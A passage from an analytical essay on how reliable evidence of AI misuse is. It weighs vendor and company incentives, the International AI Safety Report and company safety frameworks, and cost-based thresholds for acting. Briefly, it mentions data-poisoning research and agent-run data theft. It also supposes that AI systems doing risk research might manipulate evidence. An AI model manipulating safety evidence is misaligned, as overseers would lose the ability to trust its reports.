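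Knowing how much vendors copy from each other would help analysts judge whether two lists are independent enough to compare. To measure this, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, put traceable markers in files and watched for them as the files spread between vendors.

### What reporters have to gain

Security vendors sell protection, so they have much more reason to publish a finding that AI phishing has surged than a finding that it hasn't changed. Published figures may therefore overstate the threat overall, even if each one is accurate. *The Agent Incident Registry* has a similar bias, because organisations seldom report the safeguards that worked. Its largest block of records also comes from a single independent research site.

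AI companies have mixed incentives when they report misuse. Catching a sophisticated attacker advertises the model's power and the company's vigilance, but a case with many victims invites lawsuits and regulation. We would therefore expect their reports to describe many impressive operations that did limited damage. They mostly do, but they would also do so if such operations were typical, so the pattern is poor evidence of whether companies report selectively. Admissions against a company's interest are more informative. For example, Anthropic had little reason to reveal that it found the Bangui operation through an outside tip unless that was what happened.

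Academics usually have less money at stake, but they need publishable results, and some of the main studies are joint work with companies. Barracuda supplied the emails for the prevalence study, and Anthropic staff helped write the study of 250 poisoned documents. Publication doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research on the social and behavioural sciences in which only about half of published claims held up when other researchers tested them on new data. But outsiders can more often check academic work. For instance, the appendix to the Braunschweig phishing study contains counts from which readers can calculate that the reported "almost triples" is a factor of about 1.8.

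People who interpret the evidence have interests too. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains to the firm's clients what Anthropic's 832 banned accounts mean for them. The firm reports that the use of AI to improve phishing fell by 8.6%, and takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. The fall could equally come from a change in what Anthropic detects. The firm also warns that sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's models, and concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. That is plausible, but the accounts can't establish it.

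Outside confirmation is most useful when the outsider has separate access to the facts. If two independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 3, together they raise a probability of 50% to 90%. If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 75%, the same as with one finding. The 54% click rate for AI phishing, for example, is still one finding however often others quote it. An outsider who reanalyses a company's data can catch mistakes in the analysis, but not the cases the company missed. The correction to OpenAI's rating of "Stop News" needed evidence from outside the company.

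### How the international report and company frameworks use this evidence

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It keeps the four questions fairly separate. It treats AI misuse for fraud, blackmail and similar crimes as well documented, but says systematic data on prevalence and severity are limited.

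The paper has a table on cyberattacks with separate columns for the observed trend, confirmed uses of AI and AI's possible contribution. It concludes that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, citing AI's ability to do the work and several sources that describe attackers using it. It describes AI's contribution to data theft as limited and probably secondary to other factors.

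Those reasons are good evidence that AI played some part in the rise in phishing, but they don't establish how much of the rise would have happened anyway. The report acknowledges that increases in attacks could also come from better detection, and that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow confident attribution to AI. It also marks industry-affiliated references with an asterisk. Every quotation in its table rows on data theft and on developing attacks has one, so readers can see how heavily that part of the assessment depends on companies.

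The main company safety frameworks handle evidence very differently, because they are designed for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives its closest attention to risks that meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the model to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
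- Nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Most of the misuse that researchers can observe falls far below this threshold. Even if AI had caused all the consumer fraud losses reported in the US for 2024, the total of $12.5 billion would be much too small to reach it.

Evidence of past harm also plays only a limited part in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its thresholds depend on what a model could help someone do, such as whether it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Keeping that baseline fixed prevents a series of small increases in risk from going unnoticed. Under the framework, new kinds of risk may also need significant safeguards even if the harm has never occurred. In a more recent post on cyber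 capabilities, OpenAI notes that it first published the framework in 2023, well before its models reached their present level.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Persuasion fits the five criteria badly because its effects are usually gradual and hard to measure, but that is not evidence that it is harmless. OpenAI still investigates influence operations through its threat intelligence work.

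Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to the company's usage policy and research on societal impacts. It lists threat intelligence among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, to keep assessing the danger from jailbreaks. It recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make a "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of known incidents would not be enough alone.

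It then matters a great deal who judges the argument. The policy provides for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic says an April 2026 revision gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. If AI systems eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, the policy calls for very high standards of evidence, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence.

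These choices also affect regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The frameworks mostly exclude ordinary fraud and search manipulation, so they set no standard for how much evidence of either should lead a company to act.

### Acting before the evidence is strong

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, the harm they want to prevent may happen first. Evidence can also go out of date quickly. The report, which considered work published before December 2025, found no reports of fully autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had described a data theft in which AI agents did nearly all the work.

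*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. It cites debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when people played down dangers by calling for more evidence. These precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but they are weaker evidence about AI because both dangers turned out to be real. A fair test would also include false alarms.

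The dispute is partly about costs, which a likelihood ratio leaves out. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent £5 million in losses if misuse is growing, but nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the probability of growth is above 20%. Someone who puts that probability at 50% should already buy it, so the company's doubled case count doesn't change the decision. If the safeguard would prevent only £1.8 million in losses, the threshold rises to about 56%, and moving from 50% to 60% changes the decision.

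By this reasoning, cheap and reversible measures need little evidence, and Casper and colleagues' position is convincing for such measures. For example, asking finance departments to confirm large payments by phone is useful whether or not AI wrote the email requesting the payment. Measures that burden millions of honest users, such as refusing to draft emails, need much better evidence than anyone has. A possible catastrophe could do so much harm that even a small probability of it can justify expensive safeguards, if there is good reason to think they would work.

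Governments can also fund better evidence while they decide. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations and incident reporting. Better reporting should eventually make trends easier to measure, but in the first years the number of reports will probably rise because of the new rules, whether or not misuse does.
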